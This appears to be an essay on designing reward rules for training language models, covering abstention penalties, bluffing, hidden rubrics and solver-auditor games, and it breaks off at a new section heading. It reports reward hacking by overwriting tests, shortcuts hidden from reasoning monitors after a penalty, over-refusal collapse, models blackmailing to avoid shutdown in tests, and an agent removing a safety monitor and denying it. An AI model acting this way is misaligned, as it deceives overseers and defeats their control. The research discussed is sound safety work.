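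Even if coverage does fall towards zero, the loss need not grow. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking increases without limit, but they do not prove this step, and their own model has counterexamples. With equally important qualities and λ at one half, the loss is 5 per cent of the possible value when the reward scores half of the qualities, but only 0.5 per cent when it scores one in a hundred, because that one quality takes little effort from the other 99. The loss rises to 80 per cent if the one scored quality carries the weight of all hundred. Having only a few checks is therefore dangerous when they carry a strong incentive. Wang and Huang suggest giving the same AI model more and more tools and measuring the unscored qualities, but they have not yet run this experiment.

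### Guessing under right-or-wrong scoring

A reward that omits truthfulness can be changed to include it with almost no effort. Suppose a reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A model with a 5 per cent chance of being right scores 0.05 on average by guessing and 0 by admitting doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that abstaining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade answers as simply right or wrong. They argue that extra tests for hallucination will achieve little while the main tests reward bluffing.

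Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer and give 0 for "I don't know". A model with confidence p then expects

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

from answering, which is positive only if p is above t. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50 per cent, 3 for 75 per cent and 9 for 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state its threshold, since otherwise no single model can do best under every penalty.

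This repair adds one number to the rule, and anyone can still recompute a score by hand. It needs no new measurement, because a grader with an answer key can already tell a wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. The repaired rule still penalizes all errors equally and gives no credit for partial hedging.

Experiments support the basic argument. In *TruthRL* (2025), a right-or-wrong reward quickly drove abstentions to nearly zero, while models kept abstaining under a reward of 1 for right answers, 0 for abstaining and −1 for wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining can greatly reduce wrong answers without lowering performance much, particularly in larger models.

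Training doesn't always produce the behaviour that a rule rewards most. *KARL* (2026) describes groups of sampled answers that contain only errors and abstentions. Abstaining scores above the average in every such group, so a model can learn to abstain before it learns to answer.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves that a model can even drift towards refusing everything. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 4.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 82 per cent, and the model is right 60 per cent of the time. Answering everything earns −1.2 on average, and refusing everything earns 0. Because the same parameters control refusals on every question, pressure against bad answers also suppresses good ones. Meanwhile, the average reward rises towards 0, which looks like progress. In the paper's tests, within ten training steps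 the rule made language models refuse questions they could still solve.

A common training method can also change the penalty's effect without anyone editing the reward. It subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If a group of eight contains seven refusals and one answer, that answer's rescaled score is 2.65 if right and −2.65 if wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 4.5. Once refusals are this common, the model learns as if the penalty were 1 and the confidence threshold for answering were 50 per cent, although an auditor who read only the reward would expect 82 per cent for a penalty of 4.5.

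Che and colleagues propose having the model answer every question in training and report its confidence, c. The model earns a reward for being correct plus 1 − (y − c)², where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that is right 70 per cent of the time does best on the second term by reporting 0.7. After training, the developer withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. This reward is also simple enough to compute by hand.

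### When training teaches a model to bluff

Sometimes a checker can confirm only one of two possible verdicts. For example, a test can show that a program has a bug but cannot show that it has none. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a reward that gives a model b whenever it calls a program correct, and r when it calls the program buggy and provides an input on which it fails. On a buggy program, a model can bluff by answering "correct" and always earn b. If its counterexamples are valid a fraction p of the time, an honest attempt earns p × r on average. Honesty should therefore persist if p × r is greater than b. For a coding model with p = 0.735, a valid counterexample has to earn at least 1.36 times as much as the bluff.

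They tested this prediction in seven settings, covering logic puzzles, code and school maths, on models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. No run above the threshold ended in collapse, which they defined as honest verdicts on at most 20 per cent of the relevant cases. Some runs slightly below it recovered, because training made the model's attempts more successful. In nine control runs below the threshold, honest attempts earned a random reward with the same average at the start, and all nine runs collapsed. On one of the logic tasks, a simple classifier fitted before training could still tell true from false using the collapsed models' internal activity, so training had changed what these models reported more than what they could distinguish.

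The maths setting penalised wrong answers, and collapse there meant that the model refused to answer. The starting model was right 70 per cent of the time when it answered. With a penalty of about 9, which corresponds to a stated threshold of 90 per cent, the model was answering at most 3 per cent of problems by the end of both runs. In the only run with a penalty of about 3, it kept answering. A threshold that is sensible in a test can therefore cause collapse when used in training.

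Rewarding honesty too heavily also does harm. When Bottman and Oblomkov set p × r at three times b, two code models ended up recognising 45 and 52 per cent of correct programs, down from 80 and 74 per cent. With p × r at twice b, they ended up recognising 79 and 78 per cent.

Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. That division may not work inside a single model. Bottman and Oblomkov trained one of the code models on buggy programs alone, and within 30 training steps it no longer classified any correct program as correct.

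### Weaker incentives and what they cost

A developer who cannot score a quality can instead optimize the others less strongly. A KL penalty does this, since doubling its weight β has the same effect as halving every reward.

Some simple rules work only because training also limits how much the model changes. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) describes a reward of 1 for an answer that is either correct or openly uncertain, and 0 for a wrong one. A model could earn the full reward by never answering. But the trained model abstained mainly on questions it would have got wrong, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 22.3 to 40.2 per cent on one benchmark and from 49.4 to 60.9 per cent on another. According to the researchers, keeping confident answers is the easiest way to raise the reward while changing little else.

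The first section's formula for training with a KL penalty shows how this can happen when the two possible outputs are answering and abstaining. Suppose a model starts by answering 90 per cent of the time and β is 0.2. On a question it would get right 95 per cent of the time, answering earns only 0.05 less reward on average than abstaining, so its answer rate falls to 88 per cent. On a question it would get right 20 per cent of the time, answering earns 0.8 less and the rate falls to 14 per cent. With β at 0.01, the model would answer even the easy question only 6 per cent of the time.

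The same constraint also limits improvements. With a penalty of 1 for errors, a model should stop answering when its confidence is below 50 per cent. If it answers 88 per cent of the time before training and β is 0.2, it will still answer more than half the time unless its confidence is below 30 per cent. Weakening the constraint by lowering β to 0.05 raises this threshold to 45 per cent.

Che and colleagues show that a KL penalty also gives little protection against the drift towards refusing everything. If a is the probability of answering, both the push from the reward and the pull back towards the starting model are proportional to a(1 − a), so both fade as a approaches zero. The total KL penalty is also limited. For a model that initially answered 88 per cent of the time, the penalty for refusing everything is 2.12 × β per question. With β at 0.05, that is 0.11, whereas refusing improves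 the reward by 1.06 in the example with a penalty of 4.5.

Stopping early limits the pressure in a similar way, but gives up whatever later training would have added. It also relies on the damage coming late. In Bottman and Oblomkov's runs just above the threshold, honesty fell first, then recovered. On code, with p × r at 1.25 times b, it fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended. A developer who stopped during the dip would have kept the model near its worst. To choose a better moment, the developer has to measure the quality the reward leaves out, at least on a sample of answers.

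## Should the rule be fixed and visible, or hidden and changing?

A developer could hide the scoring rule and score different qualities at different times, so that a model can't neglect any of them without risking a lower score. Examiners keep exam questions secret for the same reason, since pupils who knew the questions could study only those and skip the rest of the syllabus.

Hiding the criteria from the model doesn't have to make a reward less auditable. A developer can choose at random which criteria count and log the choice for overseers, much as an examiner can publish the questions after an exam so that anyone can check the marks.

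Hiding a rule gives less protection if the rule never changes, because a model in training can learn from its scores what the rule rewards. Secrecy matters more when the model has tools, because a coding agent that can open the test file can copy the expected outputs.

### Why an employer might flip a coin

*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) describes how law schools responded to a magazine ranking with published weights. Some cut full-time student numbers to raise median test scores, or created make-work jobs for their own graduates to raise employment figures.

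In Ederer and colleagues' model, an employer wants an agent to work on two tasks, one of which the agent finds harder. If both tasks pay the same visible rate, the agent does only the easier one. Paying more for the harder task would solve this, but the employer doesn't know which task a given agent finds harder. They prove that no menu of visible linear contracts can get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, because agents are drawn to the contract that pays more for the task they find easy.

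The employer can instead announce two linear contracts, each favouring a different task, and flip a coin to choose between them. The agent learns the result only after doing the work. Suppose the chosen task pays 10 per unit of effort and the other pays nothing, and each unit of effort on the harder task causes 1.5 times as much strain. The agent's cost is half the square of the total strain. Their formulas then give these results.

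| Sure payment the agent finds as good as a coin flip for 10 or nothing | Effort on easier task | Effort on harder task |
|---|---|---|
| 5.00 (indifferent to risk) | 5.00 | 0 |
| 4.75 | 2.82 | 0.79 |
| 3.80 | 1.84 | 1.44 |
| 0.69 (very cautious) | 1.62 | 1.58 |

A cautious agent spreads effort across both tasks to avoid ending up with nothing. An agent indifferent to risk treats the coin flip as a rate of 5 for each task and does only the easier one.

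With the coin flip, the employer must pay higher wages to compensate the agent for the risk. Ederer and colleagues show that a visible contract is better if the employer knows which task is harder, if the agent isn't cautious enough, or if balanced effort isn't valuable enough. The coin flip beats every visible linear contract when, for example, the agent only slightly prefers one task and the employer values balance enough. If the employer slightly misjudges how much harder one task is, they can lose a lot with a visible menu but only a little with the coin flip.

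These comparisons cover only contracts that end up paying a fixed rate for each task. A visible contract with a curved payment rule could do at least as well as the coin flip, but Ederer and colleagues exclude such contracts because they can be hard to describe and understand.

In AI training, the developer spends nothing on rewards, so the extra risk adds no expense. But training usually maximises the average score, which makes the model like the agent in the first row of the table. Scoring only accuracy half the time and only clarity the other half gives the same average reward as always scoring both at half weight. A developer who wants balance can get it more directly with a visible curved rule, such as a reward equal to the lower of the two scores.

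### Deliberately ambiguous contracts

Many contracts use vague terms such as "due diligence". In *Ambiguous Contracts*, Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2023) ask when a principal gains from being deliberately vague. They model an ambiguous contract as a set of payment rules. The agent doesn't know which rule will apply, and judges each action by the rule that would pay least for it.

In one of their examples, the principal values two outcomes, A and B, at 2 each.

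| Action | Chance of nothing | Chance of A | Chance of B | Cost to agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No work | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Specialise in A | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Specialise in B | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.25 |
| Learn both | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.75 |

The best ordinary contract pays 1 for either outcome, A or B. The agent learns both, and the principal keeps 1. The principal can do better with an ambiguous contract that pays 1.5 for only one of the outcomes, without revealing which. An agent who specialises in A might then earn nothing. Learning both earns the agent 0.75 on average whichever outcome is rewarded. This just covers the cost of learning both, so the principal keeps 1.25.

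Ambiguity also makes each payment rule simpler. An ordinary contract has to discourage every unwanted action with one set of payments. In an ambiguous contract, each rule needs to discourage only one unwanted action, and the cheapest way to do so is to pay only for the outcome that best distinguishes the wanted action from the unwanted one. Dütting and colleagues prove that the best ambiguous contract needs only these single-outcome rules, and fewer of them than there are actions. If a better outcome must never pay less than a worse one, each rule becomes one bonus for reaching a threshold. The number of rules can still grow with the number of actions, so *Succinct Ambiguous Contracts* (2025) studies contracts limited to a few rules.

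This tactic does not work with linear contracts. If the agent's share might be 30 or 40 per cent, the 30 per cent share is worse for every outcome, so the agent plans for 30.

Dütting and colleagues prove that the principal's gain always disappears if the agent can also choose between actions at random. Suppose the agent flips a coin between specialising in A and specialising in B. Each outcome then has a chance of 1/4, so the agent expects a payment of 0.375 under either payment rule, at a cost of 0.25. That is better for the agent than learning both, which leaves it nothing. To make learning both worthwhile again, the principal has to raise the payment from 1.5 to 2, and then keeps only 1, as with the ordinary contract.

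A language model writes its answers by random sampling, so it can always randomize among them. Its training also averages over the rules instead of optimizing for only the worst one. These two economic arguments therefore give little reason to expect hiding or mixing rules to help when a model trains on its average score.

### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* nevertheless found some benefit in an experiment with rubrics. At every training step, the researchers removed a random selection of each rubric's criteria, keeping at least three. They scored all 16 answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria so that the scores stayed comparable.

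They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the models on new questions and had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge at 20 times the price, score the answers. They tracked Claude's score, the gap between the two judges' scores, the share of criteria that only GPT-4o-mini credited, and the training reward on the full rubric. They used the last measure to check whether dropout was only slowing learning.

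Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The table shows averages over steps 400 to 600 for models of this size.

| | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | Science, 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 57.4 |
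| Gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.4 | 37.2 | 29.5 |
| Criteria wrongly credited | 40.4% | 37.2% | 37.3% | 29.5% |
| Training reward, full rubric | 98.0 | 97.6 | 94.8 | 95.7 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the model without dropout peaked at 67.5, ten points above the average late in training with dropout. Stopping at that peak would have helped more than dropout did, but to find the peak the developer would have had to pay for the stronger judge during training. Removing 60 per cent of the medical criteria gave a worse result than removing none.

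The smaller gains may be due to chance, because the researchers ran nearly every setting only once. In the one dropout setting they repeated, the 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The seven-point gain in science is less likely to be due to chance.

If dropout leaves the average target unchanged, its effect must come from something else, and the researchers suggest noise. Suppose two answers each lead their group by 4 points, the first because of one criterion worth 4 and the second because of four criteria worth 1 each. If each criterion has a 50 per cent chance of removal, both leads average 2 points, but the first answer loses its whole lead half the time and the second only one time in 16. The noisier signal for the first answer may slow the learning of tricks that satisfy just one criterion. The researchers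 present this as an intuition. It is not exact, because training also rescales the scores within each group after dropout removes criteria.

Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the effect of dropping criteria at random. If three criteria ask for the same thing, dropping each with a probability of one half removes all three only one time in eight. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and removes them together. Training with it scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout in six comparisons, but the largest gain was measured against the weaker of the two repeated runs of ordinary dropout.

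### A game between a solver and an auditor

The reward can also change in response to what the models do. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train two models together, a solver that answers questions and an auditor that decides which answers to challenge.

In the simplest version, the solver gains b by bluffing with a plausible wrong answer and loses d if an audit catches it. The auditor earns c for catching a wrong answer, pays f for challenging a right one, and pays a for every audit. Neither model gains by changing its behaviour when

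share of honest answers = (c − a) / (c + f)

share of answers audited = b / d

If b is 0.5, d is 2, c is 1, f is 0.2 and a is 0.1, the solver is honest 75 per cent of the time and the auditor checks 25 per cent of answers. Doubling the penalty d halves the auditing but leaves honesty at 75 per cent, which economists call the paradox of penalties. Raising c, the reward for a catch, from 1 to 3 increases honesty to 91 per cent. In laboratory experiments, harsher penalties do reduce inspection, but people also cheat less than the formula predicts.

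A developer would prefer honest answers with hardly any auditing, but fixed rewards can't sustain that. If every answer is honest, each audit lowers the auditor's reward by 0.3 and catches nothing, so the auditor learns to stop. Bluffing then gains the solver 0.5 with no risk, so it starts bluffing again. Training doesn't reliably settle at the balance of 75 and 25 per cent either, because the two models' strategies can keep cycling around it.

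Agarwal and colleagues therefore change the rewards during training. They wrote eight reward profiles, each a table of 12 numbers. One, for example, raises the solver's reward for abstaining from 0.1 to 0.55, and another penalises missed errors more heavily. A bandit algorithm, a method for choosing repeatedly between options of uncertain value, picks one profile for each of 80 rounds. After each round, it scores the models by the developer's own standard, which gives 1 for a correct answer that the auditor leaves alone, 0.1 for abstaining and −1 for an undetected error. To choose the next profile, it draws a random number for each one around the average of that profile's past scores, with recent rounds counting more, and picks the profile with the highest draw. Profiles it has tried less often get a wider range, so it keeps testing them.

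### What the changing rewards achieved

Both models in the experiment were 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. The solver either wrote a Python program or abstained, and the auditor either wrote one test meant to expose a bug or abstained. With the adaptive method, wrong programs fell from 61.9 to 28.6 per cent of all responses on new problems. The best of three fixed-reward methods ended at 59.8 per cent, so the adaptive method produced 52 per cent fewer wrong programs.

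One of the fixed methods failed as the theory predicts. The solver improved, and by round 46 the auditor was abstaining 99.7 per cent of the time.

On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the model trained with the adaptive method gave wrong answers on 56.8 per cent of tasks, compared with 84.0 per cent for the model trained with fixed rewards of 0 and 1. But it solved fewer tasks, because it abstained much more often. By the developer's own standard, it did worse on these problems than it had before this training. Its abstentions were well chosen, however, because it failed 99 per cent of the tasks it had declined when Agarwal and colleagues forced it to answer them.

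The gains may not have come from adapting the rewards. The algorithm used each profile 8 to 11 times, and its final estimates of their value were almost the same (0.260 to 0.278), so it was close to rotating through them. The rotation also changed the average rewards. Under the fixed version of the default profile, an undetected error and an abstention both earned 0.1. Over the 80 adaptive rounds, an undetected error earned an average of about 0.02 and an abstention 0.17, which gives the solver more reason to abstain. No baseline held the rewards fixed at these averages or switched profiles at random.

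A fixed reward with those averages might not have worked, though. When Agarwal and colleagues trained a solver alone with a reward of 0.1 for abstaining and 0 for errors, it ended up abstaining on 97.5 per cent of problems. They ran each main method only once, so chance may also have affected the results.

The adaptive run reserved about 60 hours on H100 chips, a third of them for the regular evaluations. Training the solver alone took about 20 hours.

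### Who settles the dispute?

In these experiments, executable tests determined whether each program was correct. An obvious objection is that a developer who could check every answer correctly, even if doing so took a lot of resources, would already have solved much of the problem. The problem is harder when nobody can check the answers reliably.

Agarwal and colleagues reply that the final judge, which could be a person or a debate between models, only has to reject wrong answers more often than right ones. The difference between those two rates is the Youden index J from the section on rule-based checks, and the share of answers audited at the balance point becomes b / (J × d). If the judge rejects 80 per cent of wrong answers and 20 per cent of right ones, J is 0.6, and the auditor has to check 42 per cent of answers instead of 25 per cent.

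This reply works better for random mistakes than for repeated ones like those in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, because auditing won't discourage a kind of wrong answer that the judge always accepts.

The auditor could also hide errors by staying silent. Agarwal and colleagues suggest sending the judge every challenged answer and a random share of the unchallenged ones. The draw happens after both models have acted, and neither can see it. Overseers can still check the draw afterwards, so secrecy strengthens oversight here. The coding experiments don't test this arrangement.

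### Auditing a rule that changes

Random changes can be easy to reconstruct. *Rubric Dropout* uses a formula to compute its random choice of criteria from the prompt's identifier and the step number. An outsider with the formula can work out which criteria counted towards any score without knowing what happened at earlier steps. The judge also marks the full rubric each time, so the developer can log the complete score without extra judging.

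An adaptive rule needs a fuller record than a fixed one. In the solver and auditor game, the profile for round 50 depends on noisy measurements and random draws from the previous 49 rounds, so the developer has to log all three for every round. The auditor also changes, so the log must include the test it wrote for each program. An outsider can then recompute any reward from the log, but can't tell from it whether the final verdicts were right.

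The finished model is harder to explain, even though anyone can read each profile. The solver's tendency to abstain might come from the 11 rounds in which the reward for abstaining was 0.55, from the penalties for undetected errors, or from the order in which the profiles appeared. To find out, the developer would have to repeat the training with some profiles removed or reordered.

There is also less theory to rely on when the reward changes. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, notes that a well-known kind of extra reward is guaranteed not to change which behaviour is best, as long as its formula stays fixed. How quickly a reward can change without destabilising the learner is still an open question. In a single comparison with about the same total training, Agarwal and colleagues got the best results from 40 long rounds, worse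 results from 80 shorter ones, and the worst from 160. Longer rounds give the models time to adapt to each profile and leave an auditor fewer changes to explain. A short list of profiles also helps because the algorithm can try each one several times, much as a principal learns a single share faster than a long list of payments.

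## What does a model learn from a simple rule beyond the rule?

Training with a reward makes some behaviours more common and others rarer, but it does not directly give the model a goal. If two habits earn the same score on every training case, the reward does not favour the one the developer intended. The model can therefore learn a habit that fails on new cases, even if the rule scores every training case correctly.

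Suppose a company trains a model to handle expense claims and wants it to ask a manager about any claim over $500. The model earns 1 for asking about a larger claim or paying a smaller one, and 0 otherwise. By chance, every large claim in the training data is for travel and every small one is for something else. A model that asks only about travel claims and a model that asks only about claims over $500 would then both get perfect scores. But if someone later claimed $2,000 for a laptop, the first model would pay it without asking.

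An auditor who recomputed every score would find no verifier errors here. The developer would have to add claims where the two habits lead to different actions, and a few may not be enough. We can estimate the effect with the KL-penalty training formula from the first section, treating each habit as one output. Suppose the starting model follows the travel habit 80 per cent of the time and the amount habit otherwise, and β is 0.2.

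| Share of training claims on which the habits disagree | How often the trained model follows the travel habit |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| One in ten | 71% |
| Half | 25% |

Rare cases count for more when the penalty is weaker. If β is 0.02, one such claim in ten is enough to cut the travel habit to 3 per cent. But if there are no such claims, the reward can't separate the habits at any β.

Researchers' arguments about these effects are still mostly qualitative. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common, so that developers can remove the cause of an unwanted trait instead of suppressing its symptoms.

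### What cheating can teach

The same ambiguity arises when a model earns a reward by cheating. A coding model that passes a task by overwriting the tests may be learning a trick for that kind of test, but it may also be learning to ignore what the user wants whenever doing so raises its reward. Both habits produce the same edit and therefore the same reward.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to cheat on coding rewards also misbehaved more widely, and that the framing of the task changed the result.

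The instructions in the prompt could affect what a model learns from a scoring rule. If they ask for a real solution and the model overwrites the tests, the rewarded behaviour includes disobeying the instructions. If they say that any way of passing the tests is acceptable, the same edit involves no disobedience, so the reward has less misconduct to reinforce. Because the scoring rule is identical in both cases, an auditor would need to read the prompts as well as the rule to see the difference.

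Changing the framing does not fix the reward, though. The model still learns to overwrite tests, and the developer still doesn't get working code.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they answer, and developers can read these thoughts to look for shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalised a model for any shortcut it mentioned in its reasoning. The paper gives this as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes there.

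The problem arises because the penalty applies only to shortcuts the model mentions. Suppose an ordinary attempt at a task earns 0.4 on average, a shortcut earns 1, and the penalty for mentioning a shortcut is 0.8. A shortcut the model mentions earns only 0.2, but one it doesn't mention still earns 1. Training will therefore make silent shortcuts more common relative to both ordinary attempts and mentioned shortcuts.

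Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of a small existing run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, words associated with reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that tend to go with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

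If the features of the solutions give a good estimate of the number of hacks, the change for every 100 hacks at the start is as follows.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The model was hacking more often, but a developer who counted only the hacks it mentioned would have seen a fall of 10 per cent, and one who searched for suspicious words would have seen a fall of 61 per cent. The two falls differ because such words can appear many times in one answer, or in an answer that contains no hack.

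Google also examined a comparable run in which the scoring process no longer had access to the model's thoughts. The model kept mentioning hacks at a roughly constant rate in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. The exact percentages are uncertain because of the run's size and the lack of repetitions, but the direction is what we would expect from the incentives.

A model's written reasoning can serve as an independent audit only while the reward doesn't depend on it. Once it does, training shapes the reasoning to earn reward, just as it shapes the answers. If the reasoning reveals a shortcut, such as overwriting a test, a developer can still use that finding to fix the check on the answer. A model that overwrites a test would then lose its reward whether or not its reasoning mentioned doing so.

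### Right actions and the reasons for them

Good conduct in one setting may also fail to carry over to another. In fictional tests, some of Anthropic's Claude 4 models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, although they had been trained to behave well in conversation. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) considered three explanations: the training in good conduct might have rewarded misbehaviour by mistake, the misbehaviour might have spread from training in other skills, or the training in good conduct might have left a gap.

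They concluded that a gap in that training was largely responsible. Almost all of it had consisted of chats in which the model had no tools, but in the tests the model acted as an agent that could read and send emails. They suggest that, without relevant training, the model treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters from science fiction. Two findings support this view. Further reinforcement learning made even the untreated comparison model better behaved, which would be surprising if the rewards were at fault. Claude Sonnet 4 also misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

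The most direct remedy is to train on cases like the test. Kutasov and colleagues generated thousands of scenarios in which an AI could reach its goal by unethical means, and kept only the responses in which it declined. They then trained Claude Sonnet 4 to imitate them. For a second version, they added an instruction when generating the responses, such as to be open about uncertainty and avoid deception, and deleted that instruction before training. The AI declined in both versions, but in the second it more often explained its ethical reasons.

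In a third dataset, the user faces the dilemma instead of the AI. The user asks for advice about a situation where breaking a norm or evading oversight would help achieve a reasonable goal, and the AI gives a careful answer. The table shows how often the trained models misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Training data | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
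|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| Cases like the test, right action | 30 million | 15% |
| Cases like the test, right action with reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more cases | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Ten thousand examples of the right action had little effect by themselves, even though they closely resembled the test. The advice worked as well as a set of texts about cases like the test that was 28 times as large.

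The comparison does not isolate the effect of giving reasons, because the answers with reasons may also have been better in other ways. Claude drafted each answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without the rewriting, misbehaviour was 19 per cent, almost as high as with no added training. But the rewriting could have changed the advice as well as the explanation.

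Training on cases like the test improved test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in a separate automated audit, which looked for many kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the audit overall. After Anthropic trained its released model Claude Sonnet 4.5 on cases like the test, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was never trained on such cases.

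Training on the test is therefore risky as well as inefficient. Most of the problem remains, but the developer loses a way to detect it, much as the penalty on written reasoning removed the evidence of shortcuts.

Most of these experiments used imitation, which is faster to run than reinforcement learning. Kutasov and colleagues reported similar effects when they used the same prompts with a suitable reward, so the results probably apply to rewards too.

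### Getting good conduct to carry over

Other kinds of training text also helped. In one experiment, the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well, none of them written to resemble the tests. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and think any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

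More varied training cases also helped. The researchers took ordinary chats about harmful requests and kept the users' requests the same, but added descriptions of tools the model never needed and longer, more varied developer instructions. Models trained on a mixture that included these chats improved faster on the fictional tests. Similarly, adding a few irrelevant details to the expense claims might keep a model from treating travel as what matters.

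Training on well-behaved responses reduced misbehaviour more when the researchers placed an instruction to stop at nothing before those responses. Their explanation is that the instruction would normally make bad behaviour more likely, so a model has to change more to learn to behave well in spite of it.

These methods do not replace a sound reward. Kutasov and colleagues do not believe the methods would reduce the risk that a model learns to hack rewards in training environments that encourage it. They also caution that a score of zero on their tests doesn't rule out harmful behaviour in untested situations.

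### Firm rules or judgement

Companies face the same choice when they write down how a model should behave. One position favours short, explicit rules, because users can predict what the model will do and testers can check whether it complied. Written rules about refusals worked as training rewards because a judge could check them one at a time.

The other position favours principles and judgement, since nobody can write a rule for every situation. Its supporters can point to *Teaching Claude Why*, where explanations of good conduct generalised further than demonstrations of it. But that experiment compared right actions with and without reasons, not a list of rules with a statement of principles, so it supports this position only indirectly.

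OpenAI moved towards principles in October 2026, when it revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. The new version is based on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed rules on style.

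Many firm rules remain. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, users and developers can change most defaults, but not the limits that protect people. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new versions of the Spec in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found the same order of authority. Rules at the highest level, called root, can come only from the Spec itself. Users can override user-level principles, and guidelines are weaker still. The "red lines", which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) bases on human safety and human rights, are also unchanged.

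According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI's Model Spec has a new section on human oversight, under which a model should remain correctable, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring, correction or shutdown. A separate root-level rule requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless explicitly instructed otherwise, even if the task looks like a test. This rule addresses the habit of behaving carefully only when the situation seems real, which rewards alone could easily teach.

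Some of the values combine a rule with a judgement. Under harm minimisation, for example, Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists both respecting firm boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences. A tester could check the first with a list of forbidden actions, but would need a judge for the second.

According to the passages Mowshowitz quotes, a model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in cases nobody anticipated, while one that privately decides what people "really" want replaces their judgement with its own. OpenAI wants the model to raise considerations and leave the decision to the person. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they might regret it, but should not act as if they had already decided against sending it.

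Anthropic's constitution puts more weight on character than the Spec does. Mowshowitz says the constitution stresses virtue, while he still regards the Spec's values as rules of action, and he thinks the gap between the two documents may have widened. The constitution also contains hard constraints, so Anthropic does not leave everything to the model's judgement.

Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its examples are too easy, because several considerations favour the same answer. The training claims in the expense example had this flaw. If care, honesty and faithfulness to the user lead to the same answer in every example, neither a reader nor a model can learn which should prevail when they conflict. Both would learn more from a hard example with an explanation of the choice.

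Publishing a rule also doesn't ensure that a model has learned it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. Constantin notes that a week before the revision, the company reported that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. An explicit rule against evading monitoring makes such a breach easy to recognise, even when the rule doesn't prevent it.

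Principles may carry over less well than the results with Claude suggest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* hints at the same problem. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so they had not fully adopted the character they had learned to describe.

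Whether a model is trained to follow a rule or to hold a value, it may learn to do so only in settings like those it trained on. Developers therefore have to test it with unfamiliar names, tools and instructions. To test a rule against disabling monitors, they can check the system's logs, which are more reliable than the model's own account. Testing a value such as care requires them first to decide what care would mean in a situation the developer never described.

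## Does a simple rule become more dangerous as models become more capable?

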